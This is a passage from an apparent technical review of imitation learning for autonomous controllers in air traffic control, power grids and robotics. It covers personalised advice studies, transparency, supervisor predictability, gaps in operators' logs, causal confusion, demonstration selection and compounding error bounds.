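### Models of one person and models of a group

MUFASA's replays worked only because the same conflicts came up again. In real use, an autonomous controller has to solve new conflicts as a particular person would, which takes a trained model. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning*, a 2018 conference paper, found that an algorithm could identify an operator's strategy from demonstrations and apply it to similar conflicts without further demonstrations. It left the effect on acceptance to later research.

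Van Rooijen and colleagues, in *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (2019), trained networks on images of a display that shows an aircraft's safe headings and speeds. The twelve participants were novices with some knowledge of air traffic control. A model trained on one participant's decisions predicted the type, direction and size of that person's instructions reasonably well. These personal models did better than models trained on everyone's data, and they did best for people who solved conflicts consistently. This is evidence that people have individual styles that a machine can learn. The experiment did not test whether participants could predict the models' decisions.

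MAHALO, the successor to MUFASA, tested personal models with professional controllers. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses data from 32 of them (18 Italian and 14 Swedish). The simulations compared three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the individual's habits, and group advice came from a network trained on the participants' pooled solutions. Optimised advice came from reinforcement learning that ignored people's preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little detour.

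The researchers also planned to train a personal network for each participant. In the preliminary session, each person solved six conflicts six times each. The network had to sort these solutions into sixteen classes, most of them 5-degree bands of turn, and there were too few examples for it to learn stably. The researchers instead looked for a pattern in each person's six solutions to a conflict and built the personal advice from that by hand. A few people had done nearly the same thing each time, such as turning the same aircraft to the right behind the other. Most had varied the aircraft, the direction and the final distance, so their personal advice was based on a weak pattern. The group network had more examples to learn from, with 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, including the 720 from Italy.

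Four to six weeks later, the participants returned to supervise an automated agent, which handled routine tasks and proposed a change of heading for each conflict. Each participant saw two conflicts nine times each, once for each combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the screen showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings that other traffic blocked, and the highest added a written explanation that included the separation the advice aimed for. Participants could accept the advice, adjust the heading slightly, or make larger changes to the solution.

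In one of the two conflicts, where the aircraft met at an angle of 68 degrees, the two countries had opposite results. The last three rows give the average difference between the separation the advice aimed for and the one participants chose, so a small number means they changed the advice little.

| | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Separation targeted by optimised advice | 6.6 nautical miles | 10.7 nautical miles |
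| Change to personal advice | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Change to group advice | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Change to optimised advice | 0.54 | 2.02 |

The Italian participants also agreed more with the optimised advice than with the other two kinds, and rated it as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advice, which was built from those solutions. The Swedish participants preferred personal and optimised advice to group advice in this conflict, but preferred personal and group advice to optimised advice in the other.

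Much of the reversal probably comes from the optimised advice, which differed between the two countries because the researchers had given the learning program different options in each. In Italy it proposed turns of about 15 degrees 20 seconds into the scenario, with a tighter separation than most of the personal advice. In Sweden it came more than a minute and a half into the scenario and proposed a separation of over 10 nautical miles, about twice the legal minimum. The Italian participants may simply have liked an early, small turn. The weak personal models would have added to the effect, because advice based on an unstable pattern is not closely matched to the individual.

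A further analysis suggests that a match did matter, at least on separation distance. The researchers split each sample in half by how close people's usual separation was to the optimised target. In the second Italian conflict, with the full explanation on screen, the closer half changed the target by a median of zero miles and the other half by a median of 2.57. In Sweden the corresponding medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. But the researchers chose this split after noticing a pattern in the preliminary data, the halves contained only nine or seven people, and most of the many comparisons they ran were not significant.

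The group model deserves more attention because a controller trained on a control centre's historical log would be one. Its advice was close to the average of the personal models, but its reception was mixed. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (the MAHALO team's guidelines for designers), Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) see no added benefit to acceptance from advice based on a group's preferences. The favourable results for imitation come mainly from advice fitted to one individual, which a shared controller cannot easily offer.

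### Why more explanation did not raise acceptance

The MAHALO researchers expected greater transparency to increase acceptance. They found no significant overall effect, and acceptance tended to fall as transparency increased. Westin and colleagues attribute this to the display of the target separation, which let participants compare it with the separation they preferred. Those who saw a large difference were more likely to change the advice. In the second Italian conflict, agreement with the group advice rose as transparency increased, while agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell.

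An explanation that leads a supervisor to reject an unsuitable action has worked, so the researchers argue that transparency should aim at understanding rather than agreement. More worryingly, Cocchioni and colleagues, from the same project, report that the benefits were greatest when advice was highly personal and transparency was low. The team had earlier labelled this combination "Confusing AI" because the user sees the right action without knowing the reason for it. People were content not to understand the advice as long as it looked right to them.

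### From accepting to foreseeing

A supervisor can accept a proposal without having been able to predict it, because they judge it only after it appears on the screen. A supervisor who approves anything safe will accept every good proposal even if they could have predicted none of them, and the five experienced Swedes, who accepted 19 proposals out of 20, may have been doing roughly that. The faster responses in MUFASA are better evidence of predictability, since people react sooner to what they expect. But people also react sooner when they check less carefully, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

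Agreement is also a weak safeguard when the controller and the supervisor make the same mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a controller proposes a poor action in 4 of every 100 conflicts. A supervisor who misses one poor proposal in ten, and whose errors are unrelated to the controller's, would approve 0.4 of those four on average. But if the controller learned three of the four from this supervisor, who still thinks they are sound, the supervisor would approve at least three. Westin and colleagues concede that conformal automation will sometimes just reproduce human errors, and Westin warns in a thesis that it can win trust regardless of how well it performs. Neither MUFASA nor its follow-up could measure this risk, because every proposal in them was safe. A proper test would include poor proposals in each participant's own style and count how often participants caught them.

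Air traffic controllers often work in pairs, one handling the traffic and the other planning ahead, and they hand sectors over to colleagues who must understand the situation at once. An autonomous controller fitted to the person going off duty would give the newcomer a colleague's solutions, which MUFASA's participants rejected 43% of the time. (The researchers chose solutions that contrasted with the participants' own, so the usual figure would be lower.) Switching to the newcomer's profile would help that person, but the planner and the controllers in neighbouring sectors would then see the system's behaviour change with the roster. Westin makes the same point about adaptive cruise control. Each driver might like a car that brakes the way they do, but drivers can anticipate one another better if all cars brake alike.

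Supporters of personalization can answer that it need not be permanent. The 2015 paper suggests starting with advice close to the operator's own style and moving gradually towards better solutions as trust builds, so that the machine in effect trains the operator. That might get people to use a new system, but it would also change the controller's behaviour just when supervisors have learned what to expect from it, which is the problem Bansal and colleagues found with updates.

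Cocchioni and colleagues on the MAHALO team write that a future system "should not aim to only mimic human behaviour or decision making". They want it to look for the best solution where one can be defined, adapt that solution to the individual where feasible and appropriate, and explain itself when it goes against the person's preference. They note that copying one person may make the whole system perform worse, and that machine-learned solutions are generally less predictable than those of conventional algorithms with fixed rules. On that view, a supervisor may be better off with a controller that is unfamiliar but consistent than with one that usually, but not always, decides as a colleague would.

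### Newer studies, and the missing measurement

Recent work in air traffic control still mostly measures acceptance. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers and finds that personalization tends to raise it. In one of them, by Guleria and colleagues (2024), an air traffic controller with very consistent habits accepted another's solution only if it looked identical to their own, while a second, with less radar experience, was open to alternatives. Training models of these two people took more than 570 recorded conflicts, and the models predicted only heading changes. Another study by the same group offered advice that conformed to people's habits, advice that minimized travel time, and a compromise between the two. Participants liked the conforming advice best but liked the compromise almost as much, which suggests that an autonomous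 controller can depart somewhat from people's habits without losing their approval.

A trial in March 2025 compared advice trained on real air traffic controllers' decisions with advice based on expert judgement. The eight participants, all with over ten years' experience, also worked without advice, a baseline that MUFASA's final session lacked. The organizers had not released results when Unmanned Airspace reported on the trial in *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*.

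Outside air traffic control, several studies since 2024 have dealt with prediction itself. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) comes closest to the right method. Its participants watched 20 steps of another person's behaviour in a simulated environment and then predicted the next five actions. An algorithm that represents behaviour as program code matched their accuracy on the next action. But the participants were predicting a human, not a controller trained on one. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), both the agents and the predictors were machines. Access to an agent's internal plan, where it had one, was particularly helpful, but a cloned network doesn't normally produce such a plan. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) asked people how predictable their AI partners felt, but didn't test whether people could predict them.

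*Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024) gives some indirect support for the third premise. Simulated drivers that took their own predictability into account behaved more like human drivers and followed social norms that nobody had programmed. This suggests that human-like driving and predictable driving are correlated, at least when the observer is a prediction model. But if that model learned from human driving, it would predict human-like driving more easily in any case.

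*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes to estimate how predictable a person would find a robot's motion by using a statistical model fitted to motions the person would choose or endorse. This takes little effort and may often be right, but it assumes that people expect a robot to do what they would do themselves. That assumption is worth checking because of the Swedish participants who preferred the opposite of what they had just done.

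No published study appears to have measured how accurately supervisors predict what a controller trained on operators' decisions will do, compared with one trained another way. A small addition to MUFASA's design would be enough to measure this. Before the advice appears, participants would say which aircraft it will move and how.

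## What operators' records teach and what they leave out

The argument from imitation depends on the recorded decisions being good, but any large log contains some poor ones. Other decisions were sound but still mislead a learner, because the log omits the operator's reasons or the training method blends two sound decisions into an unsound one.

### Uneven skill

Operators vary in skill, but few logs record how skilled each one was. Robomimic, a public collection of robot-arm demonstrations, is an exception that includes a proficiency rating for each operator. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, used it to train policies for three tasks, each time adding 45 demonstrations from a mixed pool to a small starting set. When they drew the 45 at random, 30% came from operators rated "better" and 38% from operators rated "worse", and the policies succeeded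 40.9% of the time. Their selection method, PICKER, did not use the ratings, but 76% of the demonstrations it selected came from "better" operators and 10% from "worse" ones, and the policies succeeded 58.2% of the time.

A demonstration can complete the task and still make the trained policy worse. All the demonstrations in *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) completed the task. On one task for two robot arms, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations outperformed the published version of the same kind of policy.

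### What the operator knew

Suppose that at one recurring crossing the operator normally climbs aircraft A. In 20% of cases, the neighbouring sector has telephoned to say that the level above is occupied, so the operator turns aircraft B instead. The controller's inputs don't include the calls and are the same in all these cases. Its training loss is smallest when it gives the climb a probability of 0.8 and the turn 0.2. If it always takes the likelier action, it will climb A even when the neighbouring sector has called. If it draws its actions from the probabilities, it will choose wrongly in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Recording more crossings does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

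The log would look the same if there were no telephone calls and 20% of operators preferred turning B. In that case, always climbing A would be harmless. So when operators disagree in similar states, a developer has to find out why before deciding how the controller should treat the disagreement, and may have to ask the operators.

De Jong and colleagues' grid network may have lacked forecasts, which is another case of hidden information. One remedy is to record more. *Integrating spoken instructions into flight trajectory prediction to optimize automation* (2023) adds radio instructions to the data used for predicting flight paths. Another remedy is to give the policy a longer history, since the missing information may have been visible earlier. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a robot pushes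 a block to the centre of a table, moves away, and then returns the block to its starting place, which is no longer visible by then. When policies with a long history managed to push the block, they nearly always chose the right place. Policies that saw only the last few frames could push the block but no longer had the information about where to return it.

### Decisions that leave no trace

An air traffic controller may look at two aircraft predicted to pass 7 miles apart and decide to leave them alone. A log of instructions has no entry for this decision or for pairs of aircraft that nobody examined. If developers train only on moments with an instruction, the autonomous controller gets no examples of deciding not to act. If they label every other moment "no action", many of the examples will come from moments when nobody was making a decision. De Jong and colleagues avoided this problem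 because their experts followed a fixed rule about when to act, but people rarely have such a rule.

Operators' records also leave out the problems that successful instructions prevented. Guleria, Tran and colleagues point out in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* that historical flight tracks contain no potential conflicts, because air traffic controllers have already resolved them. A track may show a turn, but not the close encounter that the turn prevented. The researchers could simulate each scenario with and without instructions and compare the two. A developer using live records has to reconstruct from flight plans where the aircraft would have gone without the instruction.

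### Habits that break the rules

Experienced operators take shortcuts, and a controller cloned from their decisions may always take a shortcut that they only often take. Suppose that 60% of the drivers in a log roll through a certain stop sign at 8 km/h and 40% stop. A policy that takes the most common action will never stop there. A policy fitted by squared error to the drivers' lowest speed won't stop either, because it will pass the sign at their average, 4.8 km/h.

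Developers can delete recorded breaches that they can detect, or enforce the rule while the car is driving. Deletion is risky where the breach was good judgement, such as crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. The habit of rolling through also affects how predictable the car is. A supervisor who drives the same roads may well expect it, while one who relies on the traffic code will be surprised.

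### When two good turns average to a bad one

Suppose that in the crossing example half the operators turn B 15 degrees left, so that it passes behind A, and half turn it 15 degrees right, so that it passes in front. Let *x* be the turn that the policy outputs, with right turns positive. The average squared error is

½(x − 15)² + ½(x + 15)² = x² + 225

The average error is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 225. A policy that always turned B left would keep the aircraft safely apart, but its average error would be 450. Training therefore favours the policy that does nothing. The table shows the closest approach if B turns at once and holds its new heading.

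| Turn given to B | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| 15 degrees left | 10.7 nautical miles |
| 15 degrees right | 6.5 nautical miles |
| None (the average if operators split evenly) | 2.1 nautical miles |
| 6 degrees right (the average if 70% turn right) | 1.3 nautical miles |

With a 70–30 split, the averaged instruction is a small turn to the right. This is worse than no instruction, because B was going to pass just behind A and the turn brings them closer together.

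A policy can avoid this by representing both choices. The simplest way is to divide the possible turns into classes and give each class a probability. Many recent robot policies instead use diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into an action in small steps. As Jeong and colleagues describe, training mixes each recorded action with noise, and the network learns to predict the noise (diffusion) or the difference between the noise and the action (flow matching).

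This training also minimizes a squared error, but the network receives the noisy action as well as the state, and the noisy action indicates which side to favour. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 15 degrees and the noisy action is a right turn of 4.5 degrees. If the mixture is nine-tenths noise, this is very weak evidence about which way the operator turned, and the best estimate of the original action is 0.6 degrees right. The best estimate is 8 degrees right if the mixture is half noise, and 15 degrees right if it is one-fifth noise. As the steps remove the noise, the estimate settles on one of the two real turns.

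The controller's choice of turn depends on the random starting noise, so when both directions are equally likely, a supervisor can predict the turn only half the time. Fixing the noise makes the controller repeatable, but a supervisor still cannot predict which way it will turn. If predictability matters more than variety, the designer can impose a convention, such as always turning B behind A.

A controller that samples a new action every few seconds may also switch plans halfway through a manoeuvre. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well a small network could predict each action from the one before. By this measure, older regression-trained policies were more predictable than the human demonstrators. Diffusion policies were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the demonstrators, even when given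 a long history.

To address this, the researchers train the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones. When the policy runs, it can generate several candidate sequences and carry out the one whose reconstructed past best matches what it actually did. This should help a supervisor who has seen a left turn begin and wants to know whether it will continue, but it doesn't help anyone predict the turn before it begins.

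### Causal confusion

An extra input can do as much damage as a missing one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given a view of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is given the same view with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so this network has no cue to start braking.

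The driver's previous action affects both the current state (the light is on) and the current action (the driver is still braking). This link holds throughout the recordings, including any that the developer keeps back for testing, but it no longer holds once the controller chooses the actions. In a hypothetical recording of 6,000 frames, the driver brakes 20 times. Braking starts or stops in only 40 frames, so a policy that repeats the previous action matches the driver 99.3% of the time, but it would never start braking if it controlled a moving car.

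De Haan and colleagues tested how including the previous action in a policy's input affects its performance on five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations with the same kind of network, but gave one policy in each pair the previous action as an extra input. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Both policies matched unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input reduced the error on unseen demonstrations but made the policy play worse.

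They also cite another team's study of driving in the video game GTA-V, which compared a policy that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The policy with the history predicted recorded driving better but covered only about half the distance (145 versus 269). It also had about twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), although these counts varied widely.

#### The proposed fix

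The fix is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, over a billion for 30 inputs, so training a separate policy for each is impractical. De Haan and colleagues train a single network with a random set of inputs switched off each time, and give the network a list of which ones are off. They then run it with different sets switched off and fit a linear model to the total reward from each run to estimate how much each input helps or harms. The final policy keeps only the inputs that help.

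On the hill and hopping tasks, this closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. In two of the three games, it matched a policy that had never seen the extra input. However, trial runs are acceptable only where a bad policy can fail without causing harm, so for a grid or an airspace sector they must happen in a simulator. The alternative is to ask an expert what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. That helped on the two simpler tasks but not in the Atari games. The method also works less well when each input mixes several facts about the world, as camera pixels do, so for the games the researchers first had to train another network to separate those facts.

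#### Later findings

Some later fixes need less experimentation. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs only recordings but deals only with the previous action. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving model whose developers hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples, so that the model had to use other cues. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues identify misleading inputs by varying the starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert, but they tested it on only two small control problems.

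Removing the suspicious input can fail. *Aero-VPA* withheld the previous command from its cloned drone policy, but the policy relied instead on the measured velocity, which carries nearly the same information. Air traffic and power grid states contain many such traces of recent instructions, including current headings and switch positions, and the autonomous controller needs most of them.

Giving a controller an extra input can make operators' corrections less useful for training. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses operators' takeovers to train a small module that corrects a robot's main policy. The module's target is the operator's action minus the main policy's action. If the module also receives the main policy's action as an input, it can copy that action with the sign reversed, which cancels the main policy's contribution.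 The module then has to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of takeovers, which the paper proves is equivalent to cloning from scratch. Without that input, two hours of human data raised success at plugging in a connector from 10% to 53.3%.

Researchers disagree about how much this still matters for newer policies. Agarwal and colleagues trained nearly 200 diffusion policies and found that, with enough data and a suitable network, a longer history did much less harm than earlier papers had suggested. It did no harm on an easy lifting task. On two harder tasks it lowered success when data were scarce, but the drop shrank as they added demonstrations. They suspect that one commonly used network design explains some of the earlier failures, and they note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies. Guo and colleagues regard causal confusion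 as an ongoing hazard because each known instance has needed its own fix. Until someone finds a general fix, developers can at least repeat the drone researchers' test of swapping one input at a time to see which inputs a policy relies on.

### What air traffic models have learned

Most air traffic models trained on operators' decisions use simulator data. The two controllers in Guleria and colleagues' experiment resolved 612 and 571 simulated conflicts in a sector near Singapore. The first usually moved the aircraft that was farther from the crossing point and sent it behind the other, doing so in 432 cases. The second moved the nearer aircraft 323 times and the farther one 248 times.

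The researchers trained a chain of models for each person to predict which aircraft the person would move, when, in which direction, how far, and where it would rejoin its route. Each prediction was an input to the next. The models predicted the aircraft correctly in 95.1% of cases for one person and 93.7% for the other. The second person's choices, which looked mixed, were therefore almost as predictable as the first's and presumably followed a finer rule. But some of the listed features exist only after the person has acted, such as the distance from the crossing point at which the manoeuvre starts. Any model that received these before it had to predict them would have an unfair advantage, much like the network whose input included the brake light.

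Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, extended this work on behavioural cloning to eight air traffic controllers, again in a simulator, with both individual and group models. With up to 7.5% random noise added to the data, the models still chose the correct aircraft more than 92.7% of the time, with an average heading error below 5.3 degrees. An error of that size can matter, because in the crossing example a right turn of 15 degrees gives a separation of 6.5 nautical miles, but a turn 5.3 degrees smaller gives only 3.4.

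*Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) uses flight tracks from live operations, taken from a US Federal Aviation Administration data feed. Its method is a version of inverse reinforcement learning. Every position around the airport carries a penalty, as does being close to other aircraft, and a planner finds the path to the runway with the lowest total penalty for each arriving aircraft. The program compares this path with the one actually flown, then raises the penalty for positions that only the planned path visits and lowers it for those that only the real flight visits.

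The resulting paths imitate the airport's arrival routes and spacing. People can also inspect the learned costs, which is harder to do with a cloned network. However, the tracks record where aircraft went but not the instructions air traffic controllers gave them. The model can therefore plan a plausible arrival without predicting the next instruction, which a supervisor would want to know. Because the model treats spacing only as a cost, it could also choose a route with poor spacing if the route's other costs were low enough.

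### How a learner can beat its teacher

A controller trained on imperfect records can perform better than the operators who produced them. Suppose each operator chooses the best action in a certain state 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of several others at random. A policy that learns these proportions and always takes the most common action will be right every time in that state. This removes scattered mistakes, but if most operators make the same mistake in a state, the controller will make it every time.

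Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, beat a rule-based teacher in another way. Their simulated grid has 118 substations and 186 lines, and the controller can choose from 2,030 ways of rearranging the connections in a substation. The teacher works like de Jong and colleagues' greedy program, except that it acts when a line reaches 90% of its limit instead of 97%. The researchers keep the simulation results for all 2,030 actions, whereas ordinary cloning keeps only the action the teacher chooses. They score each action as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the load on the busiest line after the action, as a fraction of that line's limit. They then divide the scores by 0.01 and apply the softmax to get probabilities, which they use as soft labels.

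For example, suppose three actions would leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95% of its limit. Ordinary cloning labels the first as right and the other two as equally wrong. The soft labels are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003, so the network learns that the second action is nearly as good as the first and the third is much worse.

The researchers tested the controllers on 52 simulated weeks, each with 20 random variations. A score of 0 means a controller does no better than doing nothing, and one that completes every week scores 80.

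| Controller | Average score | Median steps survived (of 2,016) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 229 |
| Rule-based teacher | 37.91 | 1,014 |
| Network trained on the teacher's choices | 38.28 | 1,048 |
| Same network trained on soft labels | 43.84 | 1,293 |
| Soft-label network that also simulates line failures | 44.43 | 1,299 |

The best controller scored 17% higher than its teacher. Unlike the teacher, it simulates possible line failures before acting, but without this check the improvement was still about 16%. The soft-label controllers also beat two controllers trained partly by reinforcement learning. Even so, a score of 44 is far below 80, and in a typical run the grid failed before the end of the week.

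For every network in the table, the controller simulates the suggested actions in order and carries out the first one that brings every line below 90%. This help from simulation cannot explain the gain from soft labels, since the network trained on the teacher's choices had the same help and barely beat the teacher. Hassouna and colleagues argue that soft labels teach the network which actions work in many situations, whereas the teacher picks whatever looks best for the next five minutes. An action that is often good may keep the grid stable for longer than one that is slightly better now.

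Human operators' records lack the information that made this possible. A log contains the action the operator took but no scores for the alternatives, so a developer would need a simulator to produce those scores. Much of the controller's competence would then come from the simulator, and a supervisor who knows only how operators behave would find the controller harder to predict.

### Choosing which records to learn from

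Developers who cannot score every alternative can still choose which demonstrations to use. *TUCO* (2026) reviews research on this choice and distinguishes methods based on a demonstration's own properties, such as consistency, from methods based on its usefulness for a particular policy or task.

CUPID, a method from Agia and colleagues, estimates how much each demonstration helps or hurts the trained policy's chance of success. The researchers train a policy, run it 25 to 100 times, and record which runs succeed. They then estimate how giving each demonstration slightly more weight in training would change the probability of every action in those runs. A demonstration gets a high value if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. The researchers remove the demonstrations with the lowest values and train again.

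Removing some demonstrations can correct for misleading correlations. In one test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls mostly happened in front of a white background. In front of that background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top and dropped the upper book, so it succeeded only 44% of the time. After CUPID removed half the demonstrations, the success rate was 84%.

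Human ratings of demonstration quality were a less reliable guide than CUPID for choosing training data. On the robomimic tasks, another method selected more of the highly rated demonstrations, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. The benefit of selection also depends on the task. About 15% of the data was enough for a simple lifting task, but on a harder task, removing almost any demonstration hurt performance.

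PICKER selects demonstrations without the test runs. It compares an existing policy's errors on each candidate demonstration with the policy's errors on a few examples of the new task, and favours candidates whose errors point in the same direction in similar states. When the task was to put a book in the back compartment of a caddy, an image-comparison method selected 23 demonstrations that came from the same scene but put the book in the front. PICKER selected four of those and 22 from a different scene in which the book went in the back compartment.

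Selection is still unreliable. In one of Jeong and colleagues' main comparisons, random selection gave a success rate of 30.9%. Five of the six earlier methods they tested did no better, and PICKER reached 35.3%. One of those five came from *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which warns that a simple version of its approach picks many near-duplicates and covers the state space poorly.

Selecting for consistency has a similar drawback. In another of Agia and colleagues' tests, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one-third picked it up and moved it. The policy learned only to slide, and failed every time after the researchers secretly changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin. CUPID raised success to between 84% and 88% by keeping more of the pick-up demonstrations. Methods that judged quality by consistency gave those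 demonstrations lower scores because they varied more, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin. A developer who removes the less consistent records from a log may get a controller that is easier to predict in ordinary conditions but has no alternative when the usual method stops working.

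## Why errors grow where demonstrations are missing

Good operators rarely get into trouble, so their records contain few examples of recovering from it. A controller trained on those records makes mistakes, and some of them lead to situations the operators avoided. The second premise, that the controller decides as the operators did, is least likely to hold in those situations.

In the crossing example, the operators acted when aircraft A was 45 nautical miles from the crossing point and aircraft B was 48. Suppose they all turned B 15 degrees left to pass behind A, and a clone has learned this turn but sometimes makes it late. In the table, B is assumed to turn instantly and hold its new heading.

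| Delay before the turn | A's distance from the crossing point | Closest approach after turning 15 degrees left | Smallest left turn that keeps 5 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 miles | 10.7 miles | about 5 degrees |
| 2 minutes | 30 miles | 7.9 miles | about 7 degrees |
| 4 minutes | 15 miles | 5.1 miles | about 14 degrees |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 miles | 3.8 miles | about 27 degrees |

After five minutes, the turn that worked in every demonstration breaks the separation rule. A turn of 27 degrees would still have been enough, but no operator needed one, so the clone has no example of it. The clone may not turn B at all, because in the recordings operators had usually already instructed aircraft this close to the crossing point and did nothing further.

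Coverage is the extent to which the demonstrations include the states the controller will meet. Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states that the controller's own actions lead to. Suppose the operators waited until the last two minutes to act in only 20 of 10,000 recorded conflicts (0.2%). If the clone waits that long in 2% of conflicts, it meets such states ten times as often as the operators did, with only 20 examples to learn from. Some of those 20 may also be poor examples, because the operators were overloaded or had made a mistake.

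### How the cost of a mistake grows

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage this can do. Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. Suppose also that, on the states the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. Then the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

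The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner would choose differently at step t, given that the expert has been in control until then. The learner and the expert pass through the same states until the learner's first mistake, so the probability that this mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case, that step and every later one cost 1, which makes T − t + 1 bad steps. Therefore

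extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T · Tε = T²ε

For example, a controller that makes one decision every five minutes makes 100 decisions in a little over eight hours. Suppose it matches the expert 99.9% of the time, so that ε = 0.001. If each mistake spoils only one step, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1. If the controller never recovers from its first mistake, step t is bad whenever a mistake has happened by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives an expected 4.9 bad steps.

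| Steps in the run | Each mistake costs one step | No recovery after the first mistake | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

If the controller cannot recover from a mistake, doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the average number of bad steps. More than 90% of 100-step runs contain no mistake, and the rest average 51 bad steps. A developer who watched a few runs would therefore probably see nothing wrong.

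For 100 steps, the upper limit is about twice the no-recovery figure because it allows for mistakes that come early. A controller that made mistakes only at the first step, with probability 0.1, would have an average error rate of 0.001. If it never recovered, its expected number of bad steps would be 10, which equals the upper limit, T²ε.

The extra cost can be much smaller when mistakes are recoverable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) considers what would happen if the expert took over right after a mistake. If no single mistake would then add more than u to the cost of the run, the learner's extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 3, the extra cost in the 100-step example is at most 0.3. But ε now has to be the error rate on the states that the learner visits. Measuring that rate requires demonstrations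 from those states, which a log of the expert's own decisions cannot supply. Collecting such demonstrations is the idea behind the DAgger algorithm in the same paper.

The value of u depends on the situation. A wrong heading 45 miles from the crossing point may take one more instruction to correct, while the same heading at 7 miles may bring the aircraft closer than the required separation. De Jong and colleagues' 2024 grid network often differed from its teachers but still completed most days, so it must usually have been able to recover, whereas the cloned drone had no room to recover.

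### When longer runs need not cost more

According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that behavioural cloning can avoid the penalty for long runs by using a log loss summed over complete demonstrations.

Ross and Bagnell's formula keeps ε fixed as T grows, but longer demonstrations also contain more decisions to learn from. With n demonstrations of T steps each, developers have nT decisions, and the error rate per decision falls to roughly C/(nT), where C is larger when there are more candidate policies to tell apart. Mistakes can still be irreversible, but the probability of making any during a run is at most T times this rate, or C/n, which doesn't depend on the length of the run.

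If a failed run gets the same penalty whatever its length T, the expected penalty doesn't depend on T either. If every bad step adds a penalty of 1, the total grows in proportion to T, which is still slower than T².

This favourable result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, although a weaker version allows for some randomness. The network must also be able to represent the expert's policy, and that policy must stay the same throughout the run. If it changed, each step might need its own policy, and data from one step would help little in learning the policy for another. Operators' logs often violate these conditions because operators disagree and respond to telephone calls that the controller never receives.

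The result also applies best to choices from a list, such as which substation to rearrange. A chiller's speed or a steering angle can take any value, and a clone that steers 14.9 degrees where the driver steered 15 has not reproduced the action exactly. Zhang and colleagues point out that the log-loss theory requires a kind of closeness between policies that is unattainable with such continuous actions, even when the expert is perfectly consistent.

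### Exponential growth with continuous actions

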